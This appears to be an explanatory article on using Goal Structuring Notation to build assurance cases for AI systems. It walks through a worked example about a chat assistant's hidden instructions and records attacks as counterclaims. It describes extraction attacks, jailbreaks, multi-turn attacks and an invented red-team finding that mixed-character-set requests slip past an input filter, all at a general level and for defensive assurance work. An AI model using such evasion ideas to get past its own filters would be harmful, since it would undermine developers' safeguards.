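# Goal Structuring Notation for AI assurance arguments, with attacks modelled as counterclaims

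## Assurance cases, machine learning and the need to argue about attacks

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated environment. Engineers write one when somebody has to decide whether a system is fit for use, for example when a regulator is licensing a nuclear plant or a company is about to release a chatbot. When the property is safety, the argument is usually called a safety case. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing the argument as a diagram, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

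The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), an association of safety engineers registered in England, publishes the rules of the notation. Its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) requires the argument in an assurance case to be compelling and to rest on evidence. It has to show that a system, service or organisation will work as intended for a defined application in a defined environment. The application and environment matter because no one can check the claim "The assistant is secure" until the developer specifies what the assistant is for, who can reach it and what those people might try.

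*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) separates an assurance case into a claim, the evidence, and an argument that the evidence is enough to establish the claim. The argument is the newest part. The paper recounts that engineers first learned from accidents and wrote down practices to prevent them from recurring. Later guidelines were more general but still mostly listed the evidence to produce. DO-178C, the guideline for software on commercial aircraft, has 71 objectives for the most critical software and gives no explicit rationale for them. Such lists work well while new systems resemble old ones. For a new kind of system, nobody knows whether the old list is right, so the developer has to explain why this particular collection of evidence is adequate.

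According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British nuclear regulation formally introduced the safety case in 1965, and carmakers, hospitals and the managers of high-rise buildings have since adopted it. Interest from AI developers is recent. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024.

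### Why test results need an argument

In an invented example, a company builds a chat assistant on a language model. It gives the model hidden instructions, which the model processes before each conversation and must not disclose to users. Before release, a test team makes 500 attempts to extract the instructions, and all fail. The company wants to claim that the assistant does not disclose its hidden instructions.

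The test does not establish that. Even if the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, zero successes in 500 is compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true success rate of about 0.6 per cent, because 0.994^500 is roughly 0.05. An attacker who tries 100 times against a system with that rate has about a 45 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.994^100).

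Real conditions are worse, because attackers do not pick their attempts from the test team's list. The company may also have updated the model since the test, and whoever marked the responses may have looked for the exact wording of the instructions and missed a paraphrase. To answer these doubts, the company must claim that the tested attacks resemble the ones to expect, that the tested version is the deployed version, and that the marking catches disclosure in any wording. Each claim needs its own evidence. Once the company writes these claims down and connects them to the test report, it has the beginnings of an assurance case. Rushby calls most steps in such arguments inductive, meaning that they give strong reasons for a conclusion without guaranteeing it.

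Feakins and colleagues make a similar point about aircraft. An engine is safe because of decisions its designers made throughout development, and crash-free test flights are only part of the case for it. They criticise much of the recent work on safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) for relying too heavily on tests at release. In their tradition, the case starts with the design and continues until the system goes out of service, and the preferred way to deal with a hazard is to remove it. For the chat assistant, that would mean asking early whether the hidden instructions need to contain anything confidential at all, a question that would never come up in a test of the finished product.

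Some people in AI safety doubt that the argument is worth writing. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose objection Feakins and colleagues discuss, thinks that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. That seems right for a case that is developed alongside the system, but it is a much weaker defence of one that a company writes after deciding to release.

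### Where GSN came from

Before GSN, industry wrote safety cases almost entirely as narrative text, according to the University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, an account of the notation's impact. Readers of a long prose document have to work out which evidence supports which claim, and may miss an unsupported claim.

Researchers at York developed GSN in the early 1990s as part of the ASAM-II project. They drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of how people argue, and on methods for deriving software requirements from goals. Tim Kelly's doctoral thesis at York, finished in 1998, added a step-by-step method for building the diagrams and a way of reusing parts of them. The notation spread furthest in defence and aerospace. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

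Users from industry and universities spent 2007 to 2011 agreeing on a common definition of Goal Structuring Notation, and issued version 1 of the community standard in November 2011. Version 2, issued in January 2018, mostly clarified and corrected it. Version 3, issued in May 2021, made larger changes. It revised the notation for splitting a large argument into modules, added a way to attach a separate argument about how much confidence a step deserves, and introduced a notation for recording challenges to the argument. Much of what follows would have no standard form without the notation for challenges.

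Volunteers maintain the standard. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation* page describes a GSN Standard Working Group, part of the club's Assurance Case Working Group, whose members include practitioners, academics and makers of software tools. Version 3 is still the latest version, according to the club's page for the document, *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) Standard*, which lists no amendment.

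The other widely used notation is Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from the safety consultancy Adelard. Rushby finds it similar to GSN, but with more emphasis on the written justification of each step and less on the argument's overall structure. The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) is a format for exchanging assurance cases between software tools. Its publisher, the Object Management Group, approved the current formal version, 2.3, in October 2023 and released a beta of version 2.4 in September 2026 (*Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, 2026). SACM can be combined with GSN, as in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026), which uses SACM for the underlying case and GSN for the diagram, on the grounds that practitioners know GSN better.

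Writing an argument in GSN does not make it correct. SCSC states in the standard that GSN only documents what an author asserts, and recommends that people review the diagram critically, by argument and counterargument, when writing, approving and maintaining it.

### Attacks on learned systems

Safety engineers are used to failures caused by worn parts and design mistakes. A machine-learning model can also fail because someone deliberately searched for an input that makes it fail. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, surveys attacks across the whole life of a system, from tampering with the training data to manipulating the deployed model. The attacks that matter most for the chat assistant come through its input.

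The classic case is a classifier, a model f that assigns each input x to a class. An attacker looks for a change d, too small for a person to notice, such that

f(x + d) ≠ f(x).

A driver still sees a stop sign in the picture, but the model now classifies it as a speed limit sign. Vassilev and colleagues list this among the well-known examples, along with altered images that caused autonomous vehicles to swerve into the oncoming lane. High accuracy on ordinary photographs gives little assurance against these attacks, because the attacker chooses the change d for its effect and ordinary photographs do not contain it.

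With a language model, the attacker writes a prompt that gets past the model's defences and obtains an output the developer meant to prevent. This is commonly called a jailbreak. Some attackers find such prompts by automated search, and others persuade the model in ordinary language. *Towards Assurance of LLM Adversarial Robustness using Ontology-Driven Argumentation* (Bueno Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "extraction attack" for an attack that makes a model reveal its hidden instructions, which is the failure the company in the example wants to rule out.

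The difference between the two settings affects what a developer can claim. For an image, d has a size, so the developer can make a precise claim such as "no change smaller than this one alters the class". Prompts have no obvious equivalent of size. A successful attack prompt can be long, strange and unlike normal user requests, so the developer has to limit the claim another way, usually by describing the attacker.

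That description is called the threat model, and it states what an attacker wants, knows and can access, and what resources they have. For the chat assistant, it might specify someone who wants the hidden instructions, knows the product but has no access to the model's internals, can only type into the chat window, and will try for an afternoon. If the assistant also reads web pages, an attacker may be able to plant text in one of them, so a claim about the chat window no longer covers the risk.

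A guardrail is a defence in or around the model. An input filter blocks suspicious prompts, safety training teaches the model to refuse, and an output filter checks the response before the user sees it. Developers often combine guardrails and change the combination over time. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues describe an engineer who starts with a crude input filter, tunes it through experiments, and later retrains the model to resist the attack, an approach that is arguably more secure but slower and more expensive. Anyone making an argument about the assistant's guardrails therefore has to specify which ones were running.

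The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in a given test that produce the unwanted behaviour. For n attempts, it is

ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(Rᵢ; Pᵢ),

where Pᵢ is the request behind the i-th attempt, Rᵢ is the system's response, and J is a judge, either a person or a program, that returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate is only an estimate of a property of the system, the probability that an attack succeeds under a particular threat model. They define the threat model by the true criterion for success, the distribution of harmful requests that attackers might make, and the conditions under which attackers work. The estimate may be wrong because the judge departs from the true criterion, as when a program searches for exact wording and misses a paraphrase, or because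 the test prompts do not represent the distribution of requests.

Even with a perfect judge, the attack success rate depends on how the testers count. In the earlier example, 0.6 per cent for a single attempt and 45 per cent for the best of 100 attempts describe the same system. Chouldechova and colleagues also tested 100 harmful prompts while varying the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The average success rate for single attempts stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, while the chances of success for individual prompts became much more varied. A developer who reported only the average would miss this change. A success rate at the bottom of an assurance case is therefore weak evidence unless the developer also reports the threat model, the judge and the settings.

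### Where a successful attack goes

Suppose the company has written its argument. The claim about the hidden instructions is at the top, claims about the filters and the training support it, and the test report is at the bottom. Two months later, a user extracts the instructions by a method nobody tested.

If the diagram contains only supporting claims, the company has nowhere in it to record the attack. It could delete the test report, but the report is still accurate about the attacks it covered. It could quietly weaken the top claim. Or it could record the incident elsewhere and leave the diagram unchanged, so that a reviewer who opens it sees an intact argument. In each case, the reviewer cannot tell which step the attack damaged or how much of the rest still holds.

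One-sided argument is an old problem in safety engineering. *Reducing Risk in Safety Critical Systems through Early Safety Case Development* (2026), which concerns cars, describes traditional safety cases as built mainly from positive assertions of compliance or success. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find reasons that it is, and Rushby treats this confirmation bias as one of the main difficulties in evaluating an assurance case. SCSC referred to the same worry when it added its notation for challenges. The slides for *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) cite criticisms of bias in safety cases by Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review into the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft.

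Vassilev and colleagues call the range of effective attacks on machine learning "rapidly evolving", and defences often arrive after an incident. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues give the example of a method, published by Microsoft researchers in 2024, that spreads an attack over several turns of a conversation. To counter it, engineers would have to redesign their existing defences to examine the pattern of the whole exchange as well as each prompt and response. Developers of ordinary software can check public catalogues of known vulnerabilities, but Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues found no comparable maintained process for language models in 2024. They described the relevant knowledge as scattered across data, code, documents and people's heads. They propose putting attacks into the GSN diagram as counterclaims, next to the claims about the defences meant to stop them, and updating both as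 new results come in.

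## The elements of a GSN diagram and how they are connected

The company has to draw its supporting argument before it can add counterclaims that challenge it. GSN provides six core elements and two kinds of link for drawing the supporting argument, and the argument for the chat assistant uses all of them.

### Goals, strategies and solutions

A goal is a rectangle containing a claim. SCSC requires each goal to be a single statement, made of a noun phrase (what the claim is about) and a verb phrase (what it asserts). The company's top goal, G1, is "Release 4 of the assistant does not disclose its hidden instructions to users", which is either true or false. "Protect the hidden instructions" would be a bad goal because it is a task, and a task can't be true or false. This mistake is easy to make because "goal" means an aim outside GSN. "Security of hidden instructions" would also be a bad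 goal because it names a topic without asserting anything about it.

A grammatical goal can still be flawed. "The model refuses direct requests and the filter blocks disguised ones" makes two claims that need different evidence and can fail separately, so they should be separate goals. SCSC also lists words that mean little until the author defines them in a way someone could verify, including "appropriate", "effective", "normal" and "timely". An author who writes "all" or "any" often claims more than the evidence can show. A claim that the developer has identified some hazards is easy to support but adds almost nothing to the argument.

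The top goal should state what the reader ultimately cares about. SCSC gives "Interlocks fitted to machinery" as a bad example, where the author should have claimed a reduction in the risk from a hazard. The equivalent for the assistant would be "Release 4 has an input filter", which the company could easily prove without showing whether the instructions stay hidden.

A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, describes how the goals below it support the goal above. The company's strategy, S1, reads "Argument over the kinds of request that seek disclosure". SCSC suggests opening a strategy with words such as "Argument by" or "Argument across" so that the author writes about the argument. "Input filter used" would be a bad strategy because it describes the product.

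SCSC compares a strategy to the note a mathematician writes between two lines of working. Its example goes from

3xy³ + 2x²y² + 5xy = 17y

to

3xy² + 2x²y + 5x = 17

with the note "Divide both sides by y". The equations carry the reasoning and the note makes it easier to follow. Similarly, an author should be able to delete every strategy from a GSN diagram without changing the logic. This is a useful test, because authors often slip claims into strategies. Suppose S1 read "Argument over direct and obfuscated requests, which are the only kinds that work". The second half is a claim, and a doubtful one, in a box where the author has no proper way to support it.

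A solution is a circle containing a reference to an item of evidence. The reference should be a noun phrase, such as "Refusal test report, release 4" in Sn1. "Tests prove that the assistant refuses" would be a bad solution because it is a claim, which belongs in a goal.

The circle called a "solution" only points to the evidence, which is the report in the company's files. The name is misleading because it suggests a fix for a problem. The circle would look the same if the report were missing, out of date or full of mistakes. SCSC therefore wants the reference to be precise, down to the relevant section of a long document where possible, though it advises against a separate circle for every individual test.

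### Context, assumptions and justifications

The remaining elements usually go to the left or right of a goal or strategy and help the reader to interpret it.

A context is a box with rounded ends. It fixes the scope or meaning of the goal or strategy next to it, either by naming a document or by explaining a term in a short sentence. The Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Metamodel Specification* (2021), which defines the notation for makers of software tools, gives an example of each. "System design description (Ref Y)" names a document, and "The contractors for this project are BTR construction" explains who "the contractors" are. The company's context, C1, reads "Deployed configuration of release 4" and refers to a document that lists the model version, hidden instructions, input filter and settings in use. "The deployed configuration is secure" would be a bad context because it is a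 claim that needs support.

Authors sometimes put evidence in a context. In one of SCSC's examples, the goal is a claim of a certain failure rate, and the attached context is a fault tree, an analysis of which combinations of faults lead to a failure. The fault tree is the reason to believe the claim, so it should be a solution. In another example, the context is "System has no common mode failures", meaning that no single cause makes several parts fail in the same way. SCSC would make that an assumption.

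An assumption is an oval with the letter A beside it. It contains a complete sentence that the argument relies on but the author deliberately leaves unsupported. The company's assumption, A1, reads "Users cannot access the model's weights". The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. Someone who had them could use their own computers to search for successful attacks for as long as they liked, without the company noticing. The company's tests do not represent such an attacker.

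Context and assumptions are easy to mix up, but they affect a goal differently. Without C1, a reader does not know which system G1 is about. If A1 turns out to be false, the reader still knows what G1 means but has less reason to believe it.

"Weights access" would be a bad wording for A1 because it leaves out what the company assumes about access. "The input filter blocks obfuscated requests" has the right form for an assumption but would be much worse, because the company has to show that this is true. GSN would still allow it, since the notation does not limit how much an author may assume.

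An assumption attached to a goal is a condition on the claim, while one attached to a strategy is a condition on the step from the lower goals to the higher one. In SCSC's algebra example, dividing both sides by y is valid only if y is not zero, a condition that the note between the equations leaves out. In GSN, "y is not zero" would be an assumption attached to the strategy.

A justification is an oval with the letter J beside it, containing a complete sentence that explains why a goal or strategy is appropriate. The company's J1, attached to strategy S1, reads "Direct and obfuscated requests account for every disclosure that users reported in releases 1 to 3". Authors tend to confuse justifications with strategies. S1 describes how the company divides up the argument, and J1 gives the reason for that division. "Argument over two kinds of request" would be a bad justification, because it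 only repeats the strategy.

### The links and the rules for using them

SupportedBy is a line with a solid arrowhead. It leads from a goal or strategy to whatever supports it. InContextOf is a line with a hollow arrowhead, and leads from a goal or strategy to a context, assumption or justification. SCSC permits these connections between the core elements:

| From | SupportedBy (solid arrowhead) may lead to | InContextOf (hollow arrowhead) may lead to |
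|---|---|---|
| Goal | Goal, strategy, solution | Context, assumption, justification |
| Strategy | Goal | Context, assumption, justification |
| Solution, context, assumption or justification | Nothing | Nothing |

A strategy cannot lead directly to a solution, so the evidence always has a claim to support. Authors also cannot attach a context to a solution. If a test covered only one version of the filter, that fact has to go into a goal or a context higher up. Otherwise it stays in the test report, where a reader of the diagram will not see it.

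The versions of these rules written for software do not quite match the table. The Assurance Case Working Group's metamodel omits ordinary goals from the elements a SupportedBy link may lead to. This is presumably a slip, since it would forbid the most basic connection in GSN. *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momčilović, 2025), a machine-readable restatement of version 3, lists goals and strategies as possible sources, and goals, strategies, solutions and modules as possible targets. Taken alone, those lists would let a strategy lead to a solution. The table in the standard is the better reference for checking a diagram by hand.

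Every element needs an identifier, such as G1 or Sn2, that is unique within its part of the argument. Identifiers let a reviewer specify which element they dispute in a large diagram. They were optional in the Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 2* (2018) and became mandatory in version 3.

A GSN argument must not be circular, so its diagram is a directed acyclic graph, in which following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. An element can still have several parents, so two goals may cite the same test report. Bueno Momčilović declares that an element cannot support itself and two elements cannot support each other. A loop through three goals would satisfy both conditions, so detecting one requires a further check.

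Even a full search for loops catches a repeated claim only if it has the same identifier. Suppose the company supports "The filter blocks obfuscated requests" with "No obfuscated request reaches the model", and supports that with "The filter stops every disguised request". The last claim restates the first in slightly different words, so the argument is circular. The arrows form no loop, so someone has to read the text to notice.

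Context and assumptions apply to the element they are attached to and to everything that supports it. The company attaches C1 and A1 to G1, so it does not have to repeat them lower in the diagram, but nothing there may contradict them. For example, if the testers used a stricter filter setting than the one in C1, their report does not support a claim about the deployed assistant. A justification applies only to the element it is attached to, so the company would have to link or restate J1 if it needed the same reason anywhere other than S1.

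Readers take a claim's scope from higher in the diagram, so a word that changes meaning lower down can leave part of the top claim unsupported. In SCSC's example, an author may use "software" to mean all the software in the top claim but only the application software further down, and then nothing supports the claim for the operating system. For the assistant, G1 covers requests in any language. If the testers wrote only in English, "requests" at the bottom of the diagram means only requests in English.

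According to SCSC, when several SupportedBy links leave one goal, the diagram's author is asserting that the supporting goals are together sufficient to establish the goal above. If a goal has two strategies, each with its own goals beneath it, SCSC says the goal needs both lines of argument, though many readers would take one of the strategies for a backup. Core GSN has no symbol to show that either one would be enough.

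A goal may also have several solutions, and again the author asserts that together they are sufficient. The reader then cannot easily see what each solution contributes. SCSC addresses this by adding a layer of goals, one for each solution, each stating what its evidence shows.

A hollow diamond under a goal or strategy means that the author has intentionally left it undeveloped. If the company identified another kind of request that nobody had tested, it could add a goal for those requests with a diamond underneath. This would be more honest than omitting the goal, and would show reviewers where work remains. An undeveloped goal still needs an argument, whereas the author does not intend to argue for an assumption.

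### The argument for the assistant

SCSC recommends six steps for building a diagram from the top, which come from Tim Kelly's thesis:

1. State the goal.
2. Record the context a reader needs to understand it.
3. Choose a strategy for supporting it.
4. Record the context, assumptions and reasons behind the strategy.
5. Write the goals that the strategy requires, and begin again at step 1 with each of them.
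6. When a goal is specific enough for evidence to support it directly, add the solution instead.

The company starts with G1 and attaches C1 and A1 to it. It then chooses S1 and attaches J1. S1 requires one goal for each kind of request. A direct request asks openly for the hidden instructions, and an obfuscated request disguises what it wants, for example with unusual spelling. The company made 500 attempts before release, 200 direct and 300 obfuscated. According to the refusal test report, the assistant refused all the direct requests. The obfuscation test report records 0 disclosures in 300 attempts.

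| Element | Text | Links |
|---|---|---|
| G1, goal | Release 4 of the assistant does not disclose its hidden instructions to users | SupportedBy S1; InContextOf C1 and A1 |
| C1, context | Deployed configuration of release 4 | |
| A1, assumption | Users cannot access the model's weights | |
| S1, strategy | Argument over the kinds of request that seek disclosure | SupportedBy G2 and G3; InContextOf J1 |
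| J1, justification | Direct and obfuscated requests account for every disclosure that users reported in releases 1 to 3 | |
| G2, goal | The assistant refuses direct requests for its hidden instructions | SupportedBy Sn1 |
| Sn1, solution | Refusal test report, release 4 | |
| G3, goal | The input filter blocks obfuscated requests for the hidden instructions | SupportedBy Sn2 |
| Sn2, solution | Obfuscation test report, release 4 | |

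On the page, G1 is at the top with C1 and A1 beside it. S1 is below G1, with J1 beside it. G2 and G3 are side by side under S1, each with its circle underneath. Read aloud, the diagram goes like this:

> In the company's deployed configuration, release 4 of the assistant does not disclose its hidden instructions to users, assuming that users cannot access the model's weights. The argument for this claim has one part for direct requests for the instructions and another for obfuscated requests, because these two kinds account for every disclosure that users reported in releases 1 to 3. The assistant refuses direct requests, and the evidence is the refusal test report. The input filter blocks obfuscated requests, and the evidence is the obfuscation test report.

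The "therefore" at the end makes this an argument. The diagram can confuse people who know flow charts, because the arrows run down the page from claim to evidence while the reasoning runs up from evidence to claim. A flow chart of the assistant would show a request passing through the filter to the model, which then produces a response. In the GSN diagram, the claim about refusals is next to the claim about the filter, and the company could swap them without changing the argument. The diagram also differs from a plan, which would include "test the filter", because the argument relies on a test that somebody has already run.

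Authors can also start from the evidence and work upwards, which suits a company that already has test reports but no argument. The author identifies the claim that each report directly supports, then looks for higher claims that those claims support together, and tries to connect them to the top goal. SCSC recommends this only for people with experience of GSN, because spotting useful combinations takes skill. It also warns authors not to use evidence to support claims that it does not really address.

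### Patterns and modules

Many arguments have the same shape, so authors can reuse a pattern, which is an argument with gaps to fill. A pattern for the assistant might contain the goal "{Kind of request} does not lead to disclosure", where the author replaces the words in brackets. A solid ball on a link means that the author repeats the part below as often as the case requires. A hollow ball makes that part optional, and a solid diamond offers a choice, such as one of three possible supporting goals. SCSC wants each pattern to come with a written description that covers, among other things, when it applies and what work is left after using it. The author normally has to fill or remove every gap before publishing the finished argument. The exception is a template, introduced in version 3, where the author publishes the pattern with a table of values for the gaps. SCSC's example covers brake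 software with three hazards and fuel software with two, and the table saves the author from repeatedly drawing nearly the same diagram. If a cell is empty, though, readers cannot tell whether the author had nothing to enter or forgot to fill it in.

Authors can also divide a large argument into modules. An "away goal" repeats a goal from another module word for word and names that module, which holds the supporting argument. The supplier of the assistant's input filter could write its own module, make one claim public and keep the rest confidential. An author who uses an away goal also asserts that the two modules' contexts are consistent, and mistakes are likely here. In SCSC's example, one module needs a property to hold seven days a week, but the other supports it only from Monday to Friday. The filter supplier's claim might similarly hold for text but not for images. Where modules do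 not fit together exactly, authors can add a contract, which is a module containing the argument that the goals in one module support a goal in another. In version 3, a strategy can still lead to an away goal, but no longer to a whole module, a contract or a solution held elsewhere, as it could in version 2.

### What a correct diagram can still get wrong

An argument can follow all these rules and still be bad. SCSC gives "the sky is blue" as an extreme example of an irrelevant reason for believing that a system is safe. An author could write that as a goal and draw a SupportedBy link to it from "The system is safe" without breaking any of the rules about connections. OMG, in a draft annex to its own standard, calls GSN a notation and not a modelling language, although GSN does restrict which elements may connect.

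Real weaknesses in a GSN argument can be hard to see. In the example diagram in Origin Consulting's *GSN Community Standard Version 1* (2011), the top goal is that a control system is acceptably safe to operate. One branch contains the claim that the developer has eliminated or sufficiently mitigated all identified hazards, and the diagram includes the assumption "All hazards have been identified". If the developer missed a hazard, nothing in that branch addresses it, and finding the hazards may well be the hardest part of making the system safe.

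Another branch concerns safety integrity levels (SILs), which determine how rigorously engineers must develop a component. The developer gives the primary protection system level 4 and the secondary system level 2. The attached justification, "SIL apportionment is correct and complete", gives no reason for choosing those levels. SCSC accepts that a reader could reasonably question them, and presents such questions as a benefit of drawing the argument. This is fair, because the weak point is much easier to find in a small oval than in a long report, although a reader still has to find it.

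The assistant's diagram has weak points. SCSC lets authors leave "safe" undefined in a top goal, because the argument below it shows what they mean. The company has left "disclose" undefined in G1, but neither G2 nor G3 makes clear whether a paraphrase of the instructions counts. J1 is also about the past. Attackers may have found a new kind of request since release 3, and a user who obtained the instructions did not have to report it.

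The step from Sn2 to G3 is worse. SCSC's best practice is for the goal directly above a solution to state what the evidence itself shows. The company has skipped that goal, which here would be "None of the 300 obfuscated attempts led to disclosure". With it, readers would see that the company generalises from 300 attempts to all obfuscated requests, and that the test measured disclosure while G3 is about the filter. The filter may have let many or even all of the requests through, and the report would still record 0 disclosures if the model refused them.

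When evidence falls short like this, SCSC tells the author to look for more. If there is none, the author should reword the lowest claim to fit the evidence, then work back up and check every claim that depends on it. "Obfuscated requests do not lead to disclosure" would be closer to what the company tested, but the argument would no longer show that the filter works.

A reviewer who spots the problem with G3 has to report it outside the diagram if only the core elements are available. Version 3 lets the reviewer add a counterclaim against the step from Sn2 to G3, or ask for a separate argument about how much confidence to place in that step.

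## How a counterclaim challenges part of the argument

SCSC calls the notation for counterclaims the dialectic extension, because dialectic means seeking the truth by arguing for and against a claim.

### Why SCSC added challenges

Haddon-Cave's criticism of bias, which SCSC cited when it added the notation, came from *The Nimrod Review* (2009), his official report on the Nimrod accident and the organisations involved. On 2 September 2006, fuel leaked onto an exposed hot pipe in Nimrod XV230, and the aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board.

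The aircraft's safety case took nearly four years to write and cost more than £400,000. In his review, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, Haddon-Cave blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, he added that the manufacturer had failed to close off or properly mitigate 40 per cent of the risks, including the fatal one. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrods had no part in writing the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed.

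The review listed twelve shortcomings of military safety cases in general. One was that they argued that an aircraft was safe instead of examining why hazards might make it unsafe, so they tended to become self-fulfilling prophecies. Haddon-Cave recommended calling them "risk cases" instead. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) think some criticisms of safety cases rest on false premises, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible criticism.

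Haddon-Cave also warns in his speech that if the top goal of a GSN argument is that the system is safe, its authors may work backwards from the answer they want. They can record the opposite view as a counterclaim, but somebody still has to think of it. Haddon-Cave repeats Tim Kelly's observation that a safety case needs people who can build the argument and people who can criticise it, and that the critics are too often missing.

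A counterclaim in the Nimrod safety case might have read "Leaking fuel can reach a hot pipe in a bay without fire suppression". It would have stayed visible in the diagram until somebody dealt with it. However, people who accepted the safety case with 40 per cent of the risks unresolved could presumably have accepted it with unresolved counterclaims too.

### Drawing a challenge

The extension adds one link and one mark. The link, Challenges, is a dashed line with an open arrowhead that leads from an objection to whatever it disputes. The objection is an ordinary goal or solution, and it can challenge any element or link, including another Challenges link. When a challenge succeeds, the author draws a cross over the challenged element or link. SCSC calls the crossed-out part "defeated". It stays in the diagram, so readers can see what the author used to claim.

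Reviewers can therefore dispute parts of an argument that authors do not have to support, such as assumptions. In A1, the company assumes that users cannot access the model's weights. Core GSN has no notation for disagreeing with this, but with the extension, a reviewer can add a goal such as "A public server holds a copy of the weights" and draw a dashed arrow from it to A1.

Older diagrams sometimes record counter-evidence against a goal in a coloured or shaded box called a "problem". Only the colour or shading distinguishes this box from a goal, and authors could not attach it to anything other than a goal. SCSC now discourages its use.

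Suppose the company asks a red team, a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission, to test the input filter. The team finds that requests written in a mixture of character sets get through, contrary to G3, the claim that the filter blocks obfuscated requests. The argument that follows has these elements:

| Element | Text | Links |
|---|---|---|
| CG1, counterclaim | Requests in mixed character sets pass the input filter | Challenges G3; SupportedBy CSn1 |
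| CSn1, counter-evidence | Red-team log, release 4 | |
| CG2, counterclaim | The updated filter blocks requests in mixed character sets | Challenges CG1; SupportedBy CSn2 |
| CSn2, counter-evidence | Retest report, updated filter | |
| CG3, counterclaim | Nobody has adapted the attack to the updated filter | Challenges CG2 |

CSn1 supports CG1 through an ordinary SupportedBy link, so a counterclaim can have a whole argument underneath it. SCSC also allows a solution to challenge part of an argument directly, so the company could leave out CG1 and draw the dashed arrow from CSn1 to G3. That would save a box, but readers would see only the words "Red-team log" and would have to open the log to find out what was wrong with G3. SCSC wants the wording to make the point of a challenge obvious, which is much easier in a goal.

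Labels vary between sources. SCSC uses the prefix CG for counterclaims and CSn for counter-evidence. In its longest worked example, answers to a challenge get an extra C, as in CCG1. The company just numbers its counterclaims in order. *Dialectic Extension*, a documentation page for a program that draws GSN diagrams from text files, uses the terms "Counter Goal" and "Counter Solution", although the standard doesn't define these as separate elements. Some authors abbreviate "counterclaim" to CC. This can mislead, because SCSC's example of a confidence argument for an insulin pump uses labels such as CC1.3 for claims that defend the pump's design documents.

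A label beginning with CG also does not show whether a claim supports or challenges the argument. CG1 and CG3 count against G3, and CG2 counts in its favour, so readers have to follow the arrows.

"Defeater" is the literature's general word for a reason to doubt part of an argument. SCSC points out that a defeater does not necessarily defeat anything, so CG1 is a defeater whether or not it turns out to be right.

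### Unresolved, successful and countered challenges

SCSC's slides show a challenge in three situations. In the simplest, the challenge is unresolved. A dashed arrow leads from CG1 to G3 beside it, and there are no crosses. The reader can see that someone disputes G3 and why, but not who is right. SCSC considers a goal's challenge complete only when that goal has its own argument and evidence. Until the red team attaches its log, CG1 only puts G3 in doubt.

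The company reads the log, agrees that the requests passed the filter, and draws a cross over G3 to show that the challenge succeeded. It does not cross out Sn2, because Sn2 is still an accurate report of the testers' 300 attempts.

In the remaining situation, someone challenges the counterclaim itself. The engineers update the filter and replay the requests from the red team's log, and the filter blocks them all. The company adds the counterclaim CG2, with a dashed arrow to CG1. If CG2 holds, the company removes the cross from G3 and draws crosses over CG1 and the dashed arrow from CG1 to G3.

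In SCSC's slightly different diagram of this situation, the new counterclaim points at the dashed link rather than the original counterclaim. An author would do this when the original counterclaim is true but irrelevant. If the log contained only harmless questions from people who write in two alphabets, CG1 would be true but would not count against G3, which concerns requests for the hidden instructions, so only the dashed link would get a cross.

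The diagram does not show that CG2 answers CG1 only if "the input filter" now means the updated one. CG1 is still true of the filter that the red team attacked. The company must therefore also revise the configuration document that C1 refers to, but then Sn2 describes tests of a filter that is no longer in use. SCSC gives evidence from an earlier version of the software as an example of a relevance problem, so answering CG1 this way creates a new objection to G3.

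CG3 is a further counterclaim, about how attackers adapt. The red team designed the logged requests to get past the old filter. A real attacker whose requests stopped working would change them and try again, and nobody has tested whether the changed requests would get through. If CG3 succeeds, CG2 no longer answers CG1, and G3 is again in doubt.

Whether G3 has a cross at this point depends on a choice that SCSC leaves open. In its worked example, a challenge defeats its target as soon as someone adds the challenge to the diagram, and the target recovers only if someone defeats the challenge. Under this process, G3 gets a cross when CG1 appears, loses it when CG2 appears and gets it back when CG3 appears. SCSC also permits a process in which a challenge only raises a doubt that somebody must then investigate. Under that process, CG3 would not change any crosses until the company had investigated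 it.

If challenges succeed by default, anyone who can edit the diagram can defeat a goal with an unfounded objection. But if they must be investigated first, the author can leave an awkward challenge unresolved for months while the goal above it still looks intact. Readers need to know which process the company follows, because a diagram without crosses is much weaker evidence when challenges must be investigated first.

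When G3 is marked with a cross, SCSC leaves the effect on G1 to expert judgement and suggests recording the reasons in the text that accompanies the diagram. In one of its examples, a goal loses one of three supporting goals and still stands, with weaker support. It would be harder to argue that G1 still stands in the assistant's case, because G2 and G3 cover different kinds of request. Without G3, G1 might still be true, since the model may refuse whatever the filter lets through, but the diagram would contain no argument about obfuscated requests.

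Authors can leave challenges in the finished diagram to show that they considered them, or because they have accepted the remaining doubt. The extension has no symbol for an accepted doubt. If CG3 is still unanswered at release, a reader cannot tell whether the company accepted the doubt or forgot about it, unless the company records its decision.

### What the counterclaim disputes

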